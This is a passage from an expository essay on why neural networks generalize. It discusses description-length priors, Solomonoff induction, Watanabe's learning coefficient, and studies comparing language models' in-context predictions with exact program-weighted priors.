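| Random | Prediction error only | not applicable | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
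| Constructed by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-constructed network has a description about 3,200 times shorter and also makes more confident predictions on the training data, so it scores much better on the objective. Gradient descent from random weights didn't find it or anything comparable. It also failed to find the hand-constructed solution in a simpler test, where a two-layer network had to reproduce its input. The learned prior collapsed to a single bell curve, while the hand-constructed solution used several narrow ones.

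These are small experiments with one kind of prior, and a better optimizer might succeed. But they show that training can fail to find a short program even when the objective favours it.

### The volume of good weights

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory connects simplicity to the number of weight settings that work well. Its main quantity is the learning coefficient λ. As t approaches zero, the share of weight settings whose expected loss is within t of the minimum shrinks roughly like t^λ, so a smaller λ means more settings are nearly optimal.

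For a model with two weights and a loss of a² + b², the settings whose loss is within t of the minimum form a disc with an area proportional to t, so λ is 1, half the number of weights. If the loss is (ab)² instead, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is optimal. The area is then roughly proportional to √t · log(1/t), and λ is only 1/2.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, proved that the learning coefficient limits how long a description the data need under the universal prior. If M is the prior's probability for a sequence of n independent examples, and L is the average loss of the best weights on them, then

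−log M ≤ n · L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where m is a whole number that comes from the same geometry as λ (1 for the disc, 2 for the crossed lines). With a million examples, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits to the bound.

The proof constructs a program that chooses weights at random and then prints random examples from the model with those weights. The program can't choose real numbers exactly, so it picks a region of weight space and narrows it down as it prints more examples. The probability that it prints the observed data is within a factor of 5.2 of the data's probability under the model, averaged over all weights. The universal prior M includes this program, so the probability M assigns to the data can be lower than the program's by at most a constant factor. Watanabe's formula for the averaged probability then gives the bound.

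The bound shows that if a network fits the data well and has a low learning coefficient, the data have a short description. The converse doesn't hold, because the network may be unable to predict some data with a short description, such as the output of a pseudorandom generator. The result also averages over all weights, as guess and check would, and doesn't describe gradient descent.

### Does every predictor favour short descriptions?

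Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that comparing networks with the universal prior explains much. Any method that assigns probabilities also defines a code, in which an outcome with probability P has a description −log₂ P bits long. Every such method therefore favours outcomes with short descriptions in its own code, even a network that prefers random-looking truth tables.

Using a universal computer to define description length doesn't solve this problem. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal computer on which every program within given limits on length and running time runs that method. Every such method therefore approximates the universal prior for some universal computer.

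The main attraction of the universal prior is that its predictions eventually become correct on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg points out that no computable predictor can do this, by an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictions never converge to the correct bits. A trained network is computable, so it can't have this guarantee however closely its preferences resemble the universal prior.

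The guarantee also holds for mixtures that don't favour short programs. If a mixture gives one of its predictors a positive initial weight w, the mixture's total loss on any data exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, regardless of the length of the predictor's program.

Mingard and colleagues reported that networks share preferences with a common compression algorithm. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but doesn't think it useful to call those preferences a proxy for the universal prior. The important question is which kinds of data they suit.

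These arguments are strong objections to the idea that networks generalize well because they approximate an optimal predictor. But description length is still a meaningful alternative to low degree, because the two hypotheses make different predictions for long inputs. For any fixed computer, PARITY eventually outweighs a typical junta on four bits as inputs get longer, whereas a preference for low degree favors the junta. For functions of seven bits, the choice of computer can reverse the ranking by description length, and Sterkenburg's objection applies in full.

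Musat mentions a solution proposed in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), which is to measure the length of programs that have free access to all pre-existing information. This replaces an arbitrary choice of computer with a choice of standpoint, but a network's preferences might still differ from the resulting prior.

### Language models and mixtures of programs

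Researchers can compute a program-weighted prior exactly if they limit it to a small set of programs. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, did this with a tiny universal computer whose five instructions move left or right, flip a bit, and begin or end a loop. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter programs more weight.

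Even this prior depended on the choice of computer. The computer's memory starts filled with zeros, so the first output bit was 1 with only 28 percent probability. Ozelim and Zenil removed the imbalance by adding a version of the computer with 0 and 1 swapped.

In one task, language models saw examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs, then predicted its output for a new input. In the other, they predicted a program's output one symbol at a time. The best model answered 92 percent of queries correctly. But in 45 of the 46 setups where the models' probabilities were available, they were further from the exact prior's predictions than a uniform guess among 0, 1 and "end". Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the prior. As they saw more examples, models lost one correct answer for every two they gained, compared with one for every nine for the exact prior.

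The prompts didn't describe the tiny computer, so there was no particular reason to expect the models to favour its short programs. Ozelim and Zenil therefore caution that a departure from their prior isn't a sign of irrationality.

Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of language models on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Their prior covers 177,591 programs, which produce constant sequences, repeating patterns of up to five digits, or sequences in which the last one or two digits determine the next. A constant sequence takes 3.6 bits to describe and a rule based on two digits takes 20.4, so the prior gives the constant sequence about 117,000 times as much weight as the two-digit rule.

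The researchers compared each model with the Krichevsky-Trofimov code, which predicts digits from how often each has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.1 can fall at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits behind it on any sequence. After 24 digits, every model exceeded this limit on its worst sequence. The best model was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. When they extended the sequences to 256 digits for some of the models, three stayed 7 to 13 bits behind and three others kept falling further behind.

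Zenil and colleagues conclude that language models aren't estimators of Solomonoff induction, but this test doesn't measure a preference for short programs. The 3.3-bit limit comes entirely from the mixture's 10 percent weight on the frequency code, and it would hold however the mixture divided the rest among programs. The full universal prior also contains the frequency code, but may give it a weight of 2^(−100) or less, depending on the computer, so it could fall 100 bits behind that code. A gap that grew forever would be incompatible with the universal prior, but a test on 256 digits can't show that a gap grows forever.

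They also tested whether any weighted mixture of the 177,591 programs could produce the models' predictions. In 80 of 91 sets of measurements, none could. The universal prior would fail this test too, since it includes programs outside the set.

Both studies examine what trained models expect when they read a prompt, not the inductive bias that determined what they learned. A model can acquire a preference for short programs from its training data. Zenil and colleagues cite Grau-Moya and colleagues, who tried to teach networks this preference by training them on the outputs of universal Turing machines.

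### Which implementations can training reach?

In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), Zach Furman proposes that deep learning does something similar to Solomonoff induction by different means. Furman uses "program" to mean a solution that combines simple pieces, each with only a few inputs. Examples include a transformer that learned an algorithm for modular addition and an image classifier that combines simple detectors into more complex ones. Furman acknowledges that these cases don't show that networks always learn such solutions or consistently prefer simple ones.

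This kind of simplicity doesn't imply low degree, since PARITY can be built from pieces that each multiply two values.

In the discussion of the essay, Furman objected to describing deep learning as a search for simple functions rather than simple programs. That description leaves out the effective program, which is the computation a particular set of weights performs. A function has low Kolmogorov complexity if any short program computes it, but gradient descent can only make small changes to the implementation in its current weights. Two networks that compute the same function can have different gradients, so training can take them in different directions.

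On this view, simplicity depends on which implementations a learner can reach. In Shaw and colleagues' experiment, an 870-bit implementation of PARITY existed, but training from random weights didn't reach it. The view also fits the fact that PARITY is easy to implement in an LSTM but hard in a transformer.

But simplicity then has no definition independent of the learner. Furman concedes that it isn't obvious how to make "effective program" precise, and looks to singular learning theory for a definition. Troiani and Murfet note that researchers already use a local version of the learning coefficient, which describes the weights around a particular solution. Two implementations of the same function can have different local coefficients, although the function has only one Kolmogorov complexity. Like sharpness, however, the local coefficient doesn't show whether training will reach a solution.
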